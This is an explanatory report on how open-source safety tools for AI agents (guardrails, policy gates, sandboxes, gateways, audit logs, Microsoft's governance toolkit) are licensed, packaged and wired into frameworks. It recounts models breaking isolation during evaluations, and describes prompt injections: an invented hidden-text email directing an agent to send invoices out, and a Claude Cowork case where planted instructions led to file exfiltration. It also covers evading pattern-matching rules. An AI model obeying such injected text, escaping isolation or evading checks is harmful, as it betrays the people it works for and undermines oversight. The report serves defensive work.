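# How open-source safety tools for AI agents get adopted across frameworks, platforms and teams

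## What agent safety tools do and what counts as adopting one

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's mistake can directly delete a folder or leak a password, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it. Agent safety tools are programs that check, restrict, test or record an agent's behaviour. On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index, an online catalogue, listed 102 of these tools, 42 of them as open source, meaning that anyone may use, change and redistribute the code. Most of the examples below have a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and closed-source modified versions with few conditions.

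An agent's model only produces text. Everything else comes from the harness, the program that gives the model context, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. It also cites a test that OpenAI developed after its models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In that test, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. This figure is preliminary and comes from a single test by one developer, but it is consistent with the design of most agent safety tools, which attach to the harness and leave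 the model unchanged.

Developers rarely write a harness from scratch. An agent framework is a software library for building agents, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. A platform is a product or service on which other people build or run their agents, such as a cloud service, an operating system or a business software suite. These categories overlap, and de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, points out that many frameworks embed a small harness of their own. By de Macedo's definition, a harness must contain at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. A sentence in the prompt asking the model to behave doesn't qualify, because it depends on the model's cooperation.

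### One tool call, from request to effect

In an invented example, a company's agent answers email from suppliers. Someone emails to ask about a late payment. The email ends with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI reading it to send last month's invoices to an outside address.

The harness fetches the message and places its text in the model's context, alongside the company's instructions. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to use an outside function. This one names the function `send_email` and gives the recipient, subject, body and attachments as its arguments. No email is sent until the harness reads the request, finds the matching function and runs it. It does this either on the same machine or by passing the call to a separate server over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools and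 data. The function logs in with the company's credentials and sends the invoices. The harness adds the result ("sent") to the context and calls the model again, repeating the process until the model produces no more tool calls.

Security researchers call the white text a prompt injection. It can work because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Podala Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that designers should assume an attacker already controls the agent and should build every guarantee outside the model. Outside the model, software can inspect the email before the model receives it, stop the call between request and execution, filter it at the MCP connection, confine the process that runs the function, or inspect the result on its way back. Tests happen earlier, on staged tasks, and a log can record every step.

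### What each kind of tool can and cannot judge

A guardrail checks the text or data going into or out of a model. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a library licensed under Apache 2.0, lets developers define these checks as "rails". An input rail can reject or alter the user's message, for example by masking personal data. Output rails do the same to the model's answer, retrieval rails filter documents before they enter the prompt, and execution rails check a tool's inputs and outputs. The harness gets back the original text, an altered version or a refusal.

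A guardrail could catch the white text if it resembles known attacks, but an ordinary, polite request from a fraudster gives it much less to detect. Rules that match patterns are also easy to evade. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a shell command that stores the word `rm` in a variable, so that a search for the delete command finds nothing. Yang is presenting a rival tool, and NeMo Guardrails can also use a language model as the checker, which handles rewording better. Model-based checkers still miss some cases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that one such check, on its coding agent Claude Code, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions.

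A gate allows, denies or escalates a tool call before the harness carries it out, following a policy, a set of machine-readable rules. Prempti, an experimental gate for coding agents under Apache 2.0, comes from the team behind the security monitor Falco. According to *Introducing Prempti* (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, 2026), a hook fires before each tool call, and an interceptor sends the call's details, including the tool's name, the command and the file path, to Falco's rule engine. The engine compares them with the policy and returns a verdict to allow the call, deny it and give the agent a reason, or ask the user. A similar gate on the email agent could deny any message with an attachment to an address outside the supplier list, however innocent the wording.

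Prempti receives only the calls that the agent declares. If an agent writes a program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives two commands and no information about what the program does. The "ask" verdict has a different weakness, because it leaves the decision to a person who may have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts.

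A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, so it also restricts the compiled program that would otherwise get through. Anthropic built one for Claude Code using isolation features of Linux and macOS, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that its limits cover every script or program that a command starts. The ecosyste.ms package index entry *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* lists the licence as Apache 2.0. A sandbox allows or blocks each attempt to open a file or connect to a server, regardless of its purpose.

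In one attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a malicious file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the traffic through because it was going to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Gertler and colleagues distinguish two failures that a vague phrase like "security layer" would obscure. An agent can destroy files inside an intact sandbox, which is a failure of permissions, or a process can escape the sandbox, after which no approval rule can hold it.

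An MCP gateway is a shared checkpoint between many agents and the servers that hold their tools. One example is agentgateway, which is licensed under Apache 2.0 and joined the Linux Foundation's agent programme in June. The Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists authentication, access rules for individual tools, rate limits and logging among its functions. The gateway receives the caller's identity, the tool and the arguments, then forwards or refuses the call.

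Whether a tool call is allowed can depend on its arguments. In Podala Narasimha's design for agents that manage servers, a policy engine behind the gateway lets an agent request a change in the number of running copies of a program, with an engineer's approval required in production, but rejects any request to set that number to zero. The same design stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and quarantines the tool's server if the description later changes. A gateway cannot control traffic that bypasses it, so Podala Narasimha repeats the key rules at the servers' own control interface. None of these rules test whether a permitted action is wise. If the company's policy allows invoices to go to a supplier's address and a thief has taken over that mailbox, the guardrail, gate, sandbox and gateway may all work correctly and still let the message through.

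Test suites run before deployment and return scores. AgentDojo, for example, tests agents with prompt injections while they work on tasks. Yang released 300 scenarios, plus another 630 built separately, in which each proposed action comes with the verdict a good gate should give. The accompanying tool, AgentTrust, has an AGPL-3.0 licence, which is not permissive and requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. A test suite cannot stop anything in live use, and its scores depend on which cases the developers had already worked through. AgentTrust reached 96.7% on the 630 scenarios after Yang had patched its rules, so Yang does not present the figure as a result on unseen cases.

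Audit logs record what happened. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for controlling tool calls inside an operating system, each record holds the time, the agent, the tool, a fingerprint of the arguments, the verdict, the layer that issued it and a fingerprint of the previous record. Changing an old entry breaks this chain, so a reader can detect the tampering. *Prismor*, an open-source tool under Apache 2.0, also signs its chain cryptographically. Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned message has steered an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. For the stolen invoices, it would show that a `send_email` call was allowed and the email was sent.

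### From download to protection

Adoption, for any of these tools, is a matter of stages. Suppose the email company settles on a gate.

| Stage | State of the email agent | Result when the white-text message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An engineer has read about the gate and starred its repository. | The invoices leave. |
| Installed | The package is on the server, but no code calls it. | The invoices leave. |
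| Connected | Tool calls pass through the gate, which has no rule about recipients. | The invoices leave. |
| Log-only mode | A rule lists the permitted recipients, and the gate records violations without blocking them. | The invoices leave, and the log says that the rule would have stopped them. |
| Enforcing mode | The same rule blocks. | The call fails. |
| Maintained | The team updates the gate and the list, and checks that new functions pass through it. | The call still fails after the mail provider adds a second way to send. |

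The download happens at the second stage, but the invoices keep going out for two more stages. Adoption here therefore means that a tool runs in enforcing mode on real agents and that someone maintains it. Test suites and logs don't block anything themselves, so the closest equivalent for them is that someone holds back a release when a test fails, or reads a log and acts on it.

Real tools stall at each of these points. NeMo Guardrails can be connected but do nothing, because with no rails configured it will, in NVIDIA's words, "essentially forward the requests to the LLM". Prismor also works as a gate, but it starts in log-only mode. Pogorelec (2026), in *Prismor*, describes how users then pick which rules should block. Prempti enforces its rules by default, although CNCF_PLACEHOLDER recommends logging for a few sessions first so that users can tune them.

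(Correction to the sentence above: the placeholder marker should read CNCF.)

Enforcing mode also varies in strictness. Pogorelec reports that Prismor's mildest preset blocks and interrupts little, scoring 31% for coverage and 9% for friction on the project's own scale, while the strictest scores 100% and 90%. A company can truthfully say it enforces a policy while leaving most of its agent's actions unchecked.

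Maintenance is the easiest stage to overlook, because nothing visibly breaks when it stops. LLM Guard, an MIT-licensed set of guardrails, had its last release in May 2025, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, and its owners archived the code on 9 July 2026. The install command still works, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on a competing vendor's blog. Actively developed tools need attention too. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that left network limits unenforced when a policy listed no permitted domains. A team that listed none because it wanted no network access could have had unrestricted access until it installed version 0.0.16.

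### Three adopters, three decisions

The maintainers of an agent framework decide whether safety tools can attach to it. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks, offer hooks where outside code can run, but Yang found no safety rules built into them. Anyone building on a framework with hooks can use them to add a gate, but the hooks don't turn one on by default.

A platform's owner decides which safety tools come ready to use and who maintains them. Google's service for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, offers the open-source Agent Sandbox as a managed add-on. Podala Narasimha writes that customers of Amazon's equivalent service install and patch the isolation software themselves. Red Hat supports NeMo Guardrails on its OpenShift AI platform, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to apply the rails to agents' tool calls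 at an MCP gateway. Even when a platform includes a safety feature, the customer may have to turn it on. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, records that Google's Vertex AI logs requests and responses only if the customer enables logging.

The team that runs the agent sets the rules, decides when they start to block actions, and chooses who is responsible when they block the wrong thing. At the email company, neither the framework's maintainers nor the cloud provider can know which addresses belong to suppliers, or that one supplier changed its accounts department last week, so someone on the team has to put that information into the policy.

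## How licences and packaging let a tool spread

The email company has to install a gate on its servers before anyone there can write a rule about suppliers, and in a large firm a lawyer or the purchasing department can delay the installation. An open-source licence removes much of that delay. The copyright holder has already given everyone permission to use the tool, so the company has no price to negotiate and no contract to sign.

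### What the licences allow

The MIT licence fits on half a page. It lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the software, on the sole condition that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It also disclaims any warranty. Apache 2.0 is longer but grants much the same freedoms. Anyone who passes the software on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence gives no right to the maker's trademarks.

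The bigger difference between the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences is how they treat patents. Under Apache 2.0, every contributor grants users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. If a cloud company contributes code for its patented method of scoring tool calls to an Apache-licensed gate, it can't later demand royalties from the gate's users for that code. The grant also discourages lawsuits, because a user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the gate loses its own patent licence for the gate on the day it files. Patents held by non-contributors remain a risk. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Some lawyers read its permission to "use" and "sell" as implying a patent licence, but a company that wants an explicit one will prefer Apache.

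The conditions of both licences apply only when a company passes on copies of the tool, not when it runs the tool on its own servers. This removes two of the reviewer's main worries for a company that only runs it, that the company might owe money or have to publish its own code. Other worries remain because the tool's dependencies have their own licences, a guardrail may send customers' messages to a third party's model, and there is usually no supplier to claim against if the gate fails.

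Copyleft licences such as the GPL also allow commercial use, but anyone who distributes a changed version must release its source code under the same licence. The AGPL, which AgentTrust uses, extends this duty to changed versions that people use over a network. It is unclear whether a customer who chats with an agent counts as using the gate behind it, and Google avoids the question by banning AGPL code from internal use. But there is also a safety argument for the AGPL. A security vendor that improves the detection rules of an MIT-licensed gate may keep the improvement for paying customers. The AGPL would oblige the vendor to give those customers the source code, which they could then share with everyone else.

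Some AI companies write their own "community" licences, which restrict who may use a model or for what purpose. Authensor's *Best Open Source AI Safety Frameworks* lists Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe prompts and answers, under one of these, the Llama licence. Recent versions of that licence bind users to Meta's list of prohibited uses. They also require any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, says the Llama licence doesn't meet it. The Agent Security Index still lists Llama Guard as open source, in one entry with other Meta tools, so its count of 42 relies on a looser definition than the Initiative's.

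The table shows what the email company would owe if it changed a tool and built it into something for its own customers.

| Licence | Example | Customers use it as an online service | Customers receive a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | LLM Guard | Nothing | Include the copyright notice and licence |
| Apache 2.0 | NeMo Guardrails | Nothing | Include the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
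| AGPL-3.0 | AgentTrust | Offer the changed source code to the people who interact with it | Supply the source code under the AGPL |
| Llama licence | Llama Guard | Follow Meta's use policy and display "Built with Llama" | The same, and include the licence |

### Routes to a running agent

Most open-source tools spread first through a package registry, a public store of ready-built software. PyPI holds Python packages, npm holds JavaScript and TypeScript packages, and NuGet holds packages for Microsoft's .NET. The maintainer uploads a package under a name and version number. A developer then runs a command that installs the package and everything it depends on, which can include dozens of other packages. Careful teams save the exact versions in a lock file so that every server gets the same code, but they don't get later fixes until someone on the team updates those versions.

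A plugin marketplace is built into another product, such as Dify, a platform where people build AI applications largely by connecting boxes on a screen. Dify's users can add a plugin without opening a command line, so a safety tool listed there can reach people who would never search a registry.

Container images suit operations teams. An image packs a program with the libraries it needs, so it runs the same way on different servers. A safety tool in this form can run as a sidecar, a second container beside the agent's own. The agent can then be written in any programming language, and the team can update the tool without rebuilding the agent. Someone still has to route the agent's calls through the sidecar.

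The last route is bundling, in which another company ships the tool inside its own product, as Red Hat does with NeMo Guardrails. Permissive licences matter most here, because they let the bundler ship the tool without asking permission and keep its own additions closed. The bundler's customers may never learn the tool's name, and they get whichever version the bundler has chosen.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit

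Microsoft tried several of these routes at once with the Agent Governance Toolkit, which it released under the MIT licence on 2 April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages and five programming environments: Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET. The packages cover far more than a single gate would:

- Agent OS checks each action against a policy before the agent carries it out. Teams can write the rules in YAML, a plain configuration format, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar.
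- Agent Mesh gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000 that changes with its behaviour.
- Agent Runtime assigns privilege levels to agents and includes a kill switch.
- Agent SRE applies the habits of site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. One example is a circuit breaker that cuts off a failing component before the failure spreads.
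- Agent Compliance grades a deployment and collects evidence for rules such as the EU's AI Act.
- Agent Marketplace signs and verifies plugins.
- Agent Lightning enforces policies during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

A team can install any of these separately, and Microsoft suggests starting with the policy engine alone. Microsoft also describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten AI agent risks that OWASP, a software security community, listed in December 2025. That claim is based on Microsoft's own mapping of features to risks, which doesn't measure how well each feature works.

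The toolkit attaches to hooks that agent frameworks already offer, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. At launch, some integrations were further along than others. Dify had the plugin in its marketplace. Adapters for the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph were on PyPI, while the Haystack adapter was part of Haystack's own code, so it came with the framework. LlamaIndex had an integration called TrustedAgentWorker, and PydanticAI had what Microsoft called a working adapter. For containers, Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* lists a sidecar on Microsoft's Kubernetes service and deployment through Azure Container Apps. Microsoft's documentation site, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, later added deployment pages for Amazon's and Google's clouds. By then the packages also included an extension for the code editor VS Code and the Agent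 Control Specification, a common format for agent controls.

In the launch post, Microsoft called agent governance "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and said it hoped to move the project to a foundation. It was already talking to the OWASP community and to foundation leaders. There is no public sign that the move has happened. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review from some months after the launch, still describes it as an intention. The code remains in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, and Microsoft still decides what goes into the toolkit.

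Rubinlake places the toolkit in its "assess" category, partly because it had no cited production deployments to draw on. The packages are also still changing. PyPI (2026) labels version 3.3.0, of 30 April, a "Public Preview". A month later the .NET packages had reached version 4.0.0, according to NuGet's *Microsoft.AgentGovernance*, and by the usual numbering convention a new first digit means that existing code may break. Two companion packages, advertised as adding governance to an agent or an MCP server with one call, still had the preview label. The documentation site's changelog page contained only the words "Documentation coming soon".

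### Why publishers give tools away

Microsoft has an obvious reason to want the toolkit widely used, since it promotes the toolkit alongside its other products. Its launch post presents Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as the fastest way to run the toolkit in production. In a later post, under the heading "The Complete Stack for Production AI Agents", Imran Siddique, the Microsoft engineer who created the toolkit, pairs it with Microsoft's Agent Framework and with hosting on Microsoft's Foundry service. *MCP safety & evaluation with the Agent 365 CLI & Agent Governance Toolkit*, which Microsoft published in August, combines the toolkit with the command-line tool for Agent 365, Microsoft's paid product for managing companies' agents. The free toolkit can make the paid services easier for a security department to approve. However, the guides for Amazon's and Google's clouds are evidence against simple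 lock-in, and the MIT licence would let a competitor bundle the toolkit.

Authensor, a small developer, sells no cloud services. Its gate, SafeClaw, also has an MIT licence and refuses every action that the policy doesn't explicitly allow. In Authensor's sample policy, an agent may write files in one output folder and run one test program, and SafeClaw blocks everything else. It installs with one command and requires no account or payment. Authensor most plausibly gains attention by giving SafeClaw away. As part of that effort, the page that describes SafeClaw ranks it first among five open-source frameworks.

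The ranking is unreliable. Authensor calls SafeClaw the only open-source framework that blocks unauthorised file writes, shell commands and network requests before they happen, but Prempti and the policy engine in Microsoft's toolkit also stop actions before execution. The page also describes NeMo Guardrails as working only on conversation, although it has execution rails. These errors don't make SafeClaw a bad gate. But an engineer searching for a free safety tool is likely to find pages like this one, and a small developer without a sales team has good reason to write them.

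Perplexity, an AI search company, first built a sandbox for its own use, then made the code public in October 2026. Dotson (2026), in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful*, had reported on the sandbox in July as part of Perplexity's own products. Albergotti (2026), in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*, described it as the software Perplexity had been using "to combat rogue AI agents".

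Perplexity's sandbox, SPACE, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* explains that it runs each task in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down operating system. Network permissions and access keys stay outside that machine, so an agent that takes over everything inside still can't read the keys. SPACE also saves changes to the machine's state as they occur, which lets Perplexity pause, copy or restore a session. Perplexity says SPACE has run every session of its agent product, Computer, since the summer, and that this amounts to several million environments a day. No one has cited similar evidence that Microsoft uses its own toolkit.

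Open-sourcing SPACE gets Perplexity free scrutiny from outside engineers and lets it show business customers how it contains its agents. The timing also helped, because other companies' agents had broken into outside systems over the summer. CoreWeave, Akamai and Crusoe, which rent out computing power, have agreed to offer SPACE to their customers, according to TMTPost's *Perplexity将开源AI安全软件*. Offering the sandbox does not mean customers will run agents in it, but it puts SPACE in front of companies that would not have looked for it on GitHub.

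### Does open code earn trust?

Authensor makes the usual argument for open source, which is that a team can read the code to check which actions the tool intercepts, what it logs and whether private data leaves the company, instead of taking the vendor's word. This is true, and it is valuable for a program that handles every tool call, but most teams install packages without reading them. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is open source, and it was still released with its network bug.

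Reading helps even less when the tool is a model. Anyone who accepts the licence can download Llama Guard, but the file consists of billions of numbers. Nobody can tell from looking at them which attacks the model will miss, so people have to test it.

SafeClaw's developers have written 446 tests for it, and Microsoft's toolkit had more than 9,500 at launch. These tests are modest evidence because they show only that the code does what its developers expected in the cases they thought of. Perplexity's test of SPACE was more demanding. Goodtech reports that nine leading models made 118 attempts to break out and that none reached the host machine. Even so, 118 failures are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.5% per attempt, assuming the attempts were independent. The test also covered only escape, so it didn't settle whether an agent that stays inside could misuse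 a connection it is allowed to have, as in the attack on Claude Cowork.

Open code makes the biggest difference at this point, because a sceptic can run the same sandbox, test it against a newer model and publish the result. With a closed product, outsiders often need the vendor's cooperation to do this properly. Open code lets people build trust in a tool, but some of them still have to run the tests and publish what they find.

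### The safety tool as a target

A gate is an attractive target. The calls it checks often include customers' data, and an attacker who gets malicious code into a popular gate could copy that data and approve any action.

An open-source package can contain malicious code that isn't in its public repository, because people install a package that somebody built from the source. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would not have found it.

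Two kinds of record address this gap. A digital signature lets a user confirm who published a package and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record states which version of the source code went into the package and which build system produced it. Microsoft's launch post lists provenance records that follow SLSA, an industry scheme for protecting the steps between source code and finished package. Signatures seem to have taken longer. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit v2.3.0*, release notes that survive on an unofficial mirror of the repository, describes the packages as previews for testing only, not official Microsoft-signed releases. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit v3.0.0*, on the same mirror, announces the first signed release. A company that installed the earlier version might reasonably have assumed from the name that it was an official Microsoft release.

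Neither record shows that the code is safe. If a maintainer turns malicious, or an attacker takes over the maintainer's account, the build system will still sign and document the bad version. Relying on less outside code reduces the risk. Authensor says SafeClaw has no runtime dependencies, which would rule out attacks through them. But its recommended install command weakens this protection because it names no version, so a new user downloads and runs whatever was last published from Authensor's account. Microsoft pins dependencies by cryptographic fingerprint, but only for the tools in its own build process. Users of either product have to pin the versions on their own servers.

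### New terms and new owners

A licence covers code already released. The maker can release the next version under different terms, and neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 prevents this. HashiCorp did so in August 2023 with Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud servers, when it switched to a licence that bars competing products. Users kept their rights to the older versions, and a group of them continued developing the last open one under the name OpenTofu. Companies with a strong commercial interest in the code backed that group. A small gate with two hundred users might not find anyone to continue its development.

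Other products are only partly open from the start. The Agent Security Index lists Guardrails AI, a library for checking model outputs, as "Open source + commercial". Vendors commonly offer a free library with a paid dashboard or hosted service on top. Before relying on such a product, a team needs to know whether the open or the commercial part does the blocking. If the open part relies on the vendor's server for each decision, the licence won't be much use if that server shuts down.

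Companies in this market also change hands often. The index lists 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. Check Point now owns Lakera Guard, and F5 owns CalypsoAI. After a sale, customers of a closed product depend on the buyer's plans for it, while users of an open one keep the code but can lose the people who worked on it. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard, in 2025, and LLM Guard had its last release that May. The timing suggests that the sale may have ended the project, but doesn't prove it.

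Deno's users have more warning. Deno is an MIT-licensed program for running JavaScript. By default it blocks scripts from accessing files or the network, which makes it a convenient sandbox for code that agents write. Cloudflare bought the company that makes Deno in the autumn of 2026, and Willison (2026) reports that Cloudflare will not maintain the program beyond the next year. A project can also fade without a sale. The index still lists Vigil, a scanner for prompt injections, as open source, but nobody has pushed code to it since January 2024.

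Anyone may continue developing Vigil or LLM Guard, but nobody is obliged to. A permissive licence also doesn't oblige a company to install a tool, write a sensible policy for it or apply fixes, and it gives the company no right to demand fixes from the maker. Microsoft's launch post said that "Optional security tends to go unadopted", and gave this as the reason for building its checks into the path of every action. But a developer must first install and configure the toolkit, and the agent runs normally without it.

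## How one tool is made to work with many agent frameworks

To switch on a gate, a developer has to connect it to the code that runs the agent's tool calls, which each framework organises differently. Suppose the email company built its supplier agent with LangChain and a warehouse agent with CrewAI. The gate's makers could add their check to a copy of each framework, but they would have to repeat the edits for every new release of either framework. They can avoid this work by using extension points, which are places where a framework stops and runs a function that somebody else has written.

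### Where outside code can attach

A callback is a function that the developer gives the framework to run when a particular event happens, such as the start of a tool call. A decorator is a label above a function in the code. CrewAI, for example, runs any function labelled `@before_tool_call` before each tool call. Middleware wraps a step, so it receives the request first, can pass it on or stop it, and handles any result that comes back. A plugin bundles several such functions so that the developer can register them together.

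An adapter is the code that connects one safety tool to one framework. The extension point it uses limits what it can do. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft set of rules for the Agent Governance Toolkit's adapters, covers ten frameworks and model interfaces. The table shows the recommended connection for six of them.

| Framework | Extension point | What it means for a check |
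|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Middleware | The check gets the tool's name and arguments before the call. |
| CrewAI | Decorators | The check applies to every group of agents in the same process. |
| Google ADK | Plugin | The check can also cap the number of tool calls and agent starts. |
| AutoGen | Message handler | A blocked message disappears without any explanation to the agent. |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Run hooks | Before a call, the check compares only the tool's name with a list. |
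| smolagents | Step callback | The check runs after each step. |

With the OpenAI Agents SDK, the recommended hook could block `send_email` entirely, but it couldn't block only messages to strangers. Microsoft offers a separate wrapper for individual tools that also searches for forbidden patterns. With smolagents, a Hugging Face library, the email may already have been sent by the time the callback runs. Microsoft's older smolagents adapter replaced each tool's function, so it could stop a call before it ran, but under the contract, developers should move away from it. Two companies with the same toolkit and policy can therefore get different protection, depending on the framework and integration they use.

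Some frameworks give outside code more options. According to Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop*, a hook in Dapr Agents can rewrite a tool call's arguments, refuse the call, pause it for a person's approval, or return a saved result without running the tool.

### One check, in order

The host is the program that runs the agent and asks for a verdict, usually the framework together with the adapter. When the model asks to send last month's invoices to an outside address, a check before the call has five steps:

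1. **Interception.** The framework reaches its extension point and runs the adapter before it runs `send_email`.
2. **Context.** The adapter translates the framework's own data into the gate's format. Microsoft's version records the tool's name, its arguments, the agent's identity and an ID for the call. The adapter may add the user's role or a list of earlier calls.
3. **Evaluation.** The gate compares this record with the policy. Microsoft's toolkit first consults any outside policy engine, then checks the number of calls so far, the time elapsed, forbidden patterns, the need for human approval and the model's confidence score.
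4. **Verdict.** The gate returns its answer, normally with a reason.
5. **Enforcement.** The host runs the function, blocks it or asks a person.

The gate relies on the adapter to enforce its decisions, so if the adapter ignores a "deny", the email is sent. The toolkit's default policy wouldn't stop it either, because it allows ten calls and 300 seconds and treats an empty list of permitted tools as permission to use all of them.

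The toolkit also copies the policy at the start of each session, so later changes don't affect an agent that is already running. This prevents an attacker from loosening the rules mid-session by changing the policy, but it means a security team has to restart the session to apply stricter rules.

Sometimes the check produces no verdict, because the policy file has a typing error or a classifier's server is down. A gate *fails open* if the host then runs the call anyway, and *fails closed* if the host blocks it. The difference matters most under attack, because if a malformed attachment can crash a gate that fails open, anyone who can send that attachment can bypass the gate. But if a gate fails closed, a fault in the checker can stop every agent that depends on it.

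Microsoft's contract requires adapters to deny the call after any error in evaluating the policy. But in its AutoGen section, an adapter that can't load the component that recognises tool calls skips the tool rules and only scans message text.

### Eighty adapters or eighteen connections

Making ten safety tools work with eight frameworks takes 10 × 8 = 80 adapters if each pair needs its own. If they all share one interface, each tool and each framework connects to it once, which makes 10 + 8 = 18 connections. A ninth framework then needs one new connection instead of ten new adapters.

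Developers are already duplicating this work. At least four projects have separately written adapters for both LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Microsoft has one for each, Agent Assembly's *Framework support* and CapFence's *Compatibility Matrix* list their own, and *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes another set. Not every tool has an adapter for every framework, because small projects skip the less popular ones. Users of those frameworks then have fewer safety tools to choose from.

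The safety tool's makers usually maintain the adapters, but they don't control the framework's release schedule. Bernstein is a program that connects to coding agents, and its *Adapter conformance canary* describes how a new agent release can break an unchanged adapter by renaming an option, dropping a command or changing the output format. Bernstein's developers run a nightly test against eight coding agents to find breaks before users do. Agent Assembly requires each adapter to declare which framework versions it supports. CapFence's developers tell users whose version no longer matches to build the connection themselves from a general template. This leaves the maintenance to users, who are less likely than the tool's makers to have planned for it.

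Sometimes a framework is phased out. AutoGen is in maintenance mode, according to the software vendor Atlan, and Microsoft now directs development to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. OpenAI scheduled the Assistants API, another of the ten targets in Microsoft's contract, for shutdown in August 2026.

Safety tools change too. Rubinlake notes that version 4.0.0 of Microsoft's toolkit merged 45 Python packages into five. Microsoft's *Framework adapters for the Agent Governance Toolkit* says the adapters are now in a single package and directs users of the old adapters to a migration guide. To make such changes less disruptive, the contract keeps outdated connection methods working for at least two minor releases, with a warning at each use.

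If a framework stops calling the adapter's hook after an update, the agent keeps working and nothing appears in the log. This is worse than an adapter crash, which someone will notice. A team can catch the problem by attempting a forbidden call after every update and confirming that it fails.

### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft published the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* on 2 June 2026 as a proposal for the shared interface. It comes with working code under the MIT licence. Microsoft has since made it the policy layer for version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit. In ACS, the host gathers the context, an engine written in Rust makes the decision, and the host then enforces it. Developers can call the engine from Python, Node.js, .NET or Rust.

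A configuration file called the manifest sets which policy applies at which moment. ACS defines eight of these moments, called intervention points. The checks in the right-hand column are invented examples for the email agent.

| Intervention point | When the host asks for a verdict | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | The agent has the approved settings. |
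| `input` | When a request arrives | The supplier's email contains no hidden text. |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model gets the prompt | The prompt contains no passwords. |
| `post_model_call` | Before the host acts on the model's response | The model has requested only known tools. |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The recipient is on the supplier list. |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result goes back to the agent | A mailbox search found no payroll messages. |
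| `output` | Before the final answer leaves | The answer contains no bank details. |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | The session summary is complete. |

At each point the host submits a snapshot, a structured record of the agent's current situation. The engine turns it into a standard policy input with five main parts:

- `intervention_point` gives the moment of the check.
- `policy_target` holds the item under examination, such as the arguments of a tool call.
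- `snapshot` holds the wider context, which may include the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals.
- `annotations` holds findings from classifiers, language models or outside services that ran before the policy.
- `tool` holds the tool's name, its security labels and its clearance, meaning the most sensitive kind of data it may handle.

The launch version had four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action go ahead, "warn" allows it but records a warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to a person or an approval system. The policy could also attach "effects", such as blanking out an account number. The toolkit's version of ACS replaced effects with a fifth verdict, "transform", which gives the host a changed version of the text or arguments to use instead.

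According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, the host responds to "escalate" by calling a function that the developer has supplied. The function can approve the action, refuse it or suspend it until someone answers. If the developer hasn't supplied a function, the host blocks the action.

The engine keeps no memory between checks, so the same manifest, snapshot and annotations always produce the same verdict. This makes a disputed decision easy to reproduce, but any rule that depends on earlier events must rely on the host's records. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may post meeting summaries to the chat service Slack until it reads a confidential document. To enforce this, the host must label the document as confidential and include that label in every later snapshot, so the policy can compare it with the Slack tool's clearance.

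### One manifest, two programming languages

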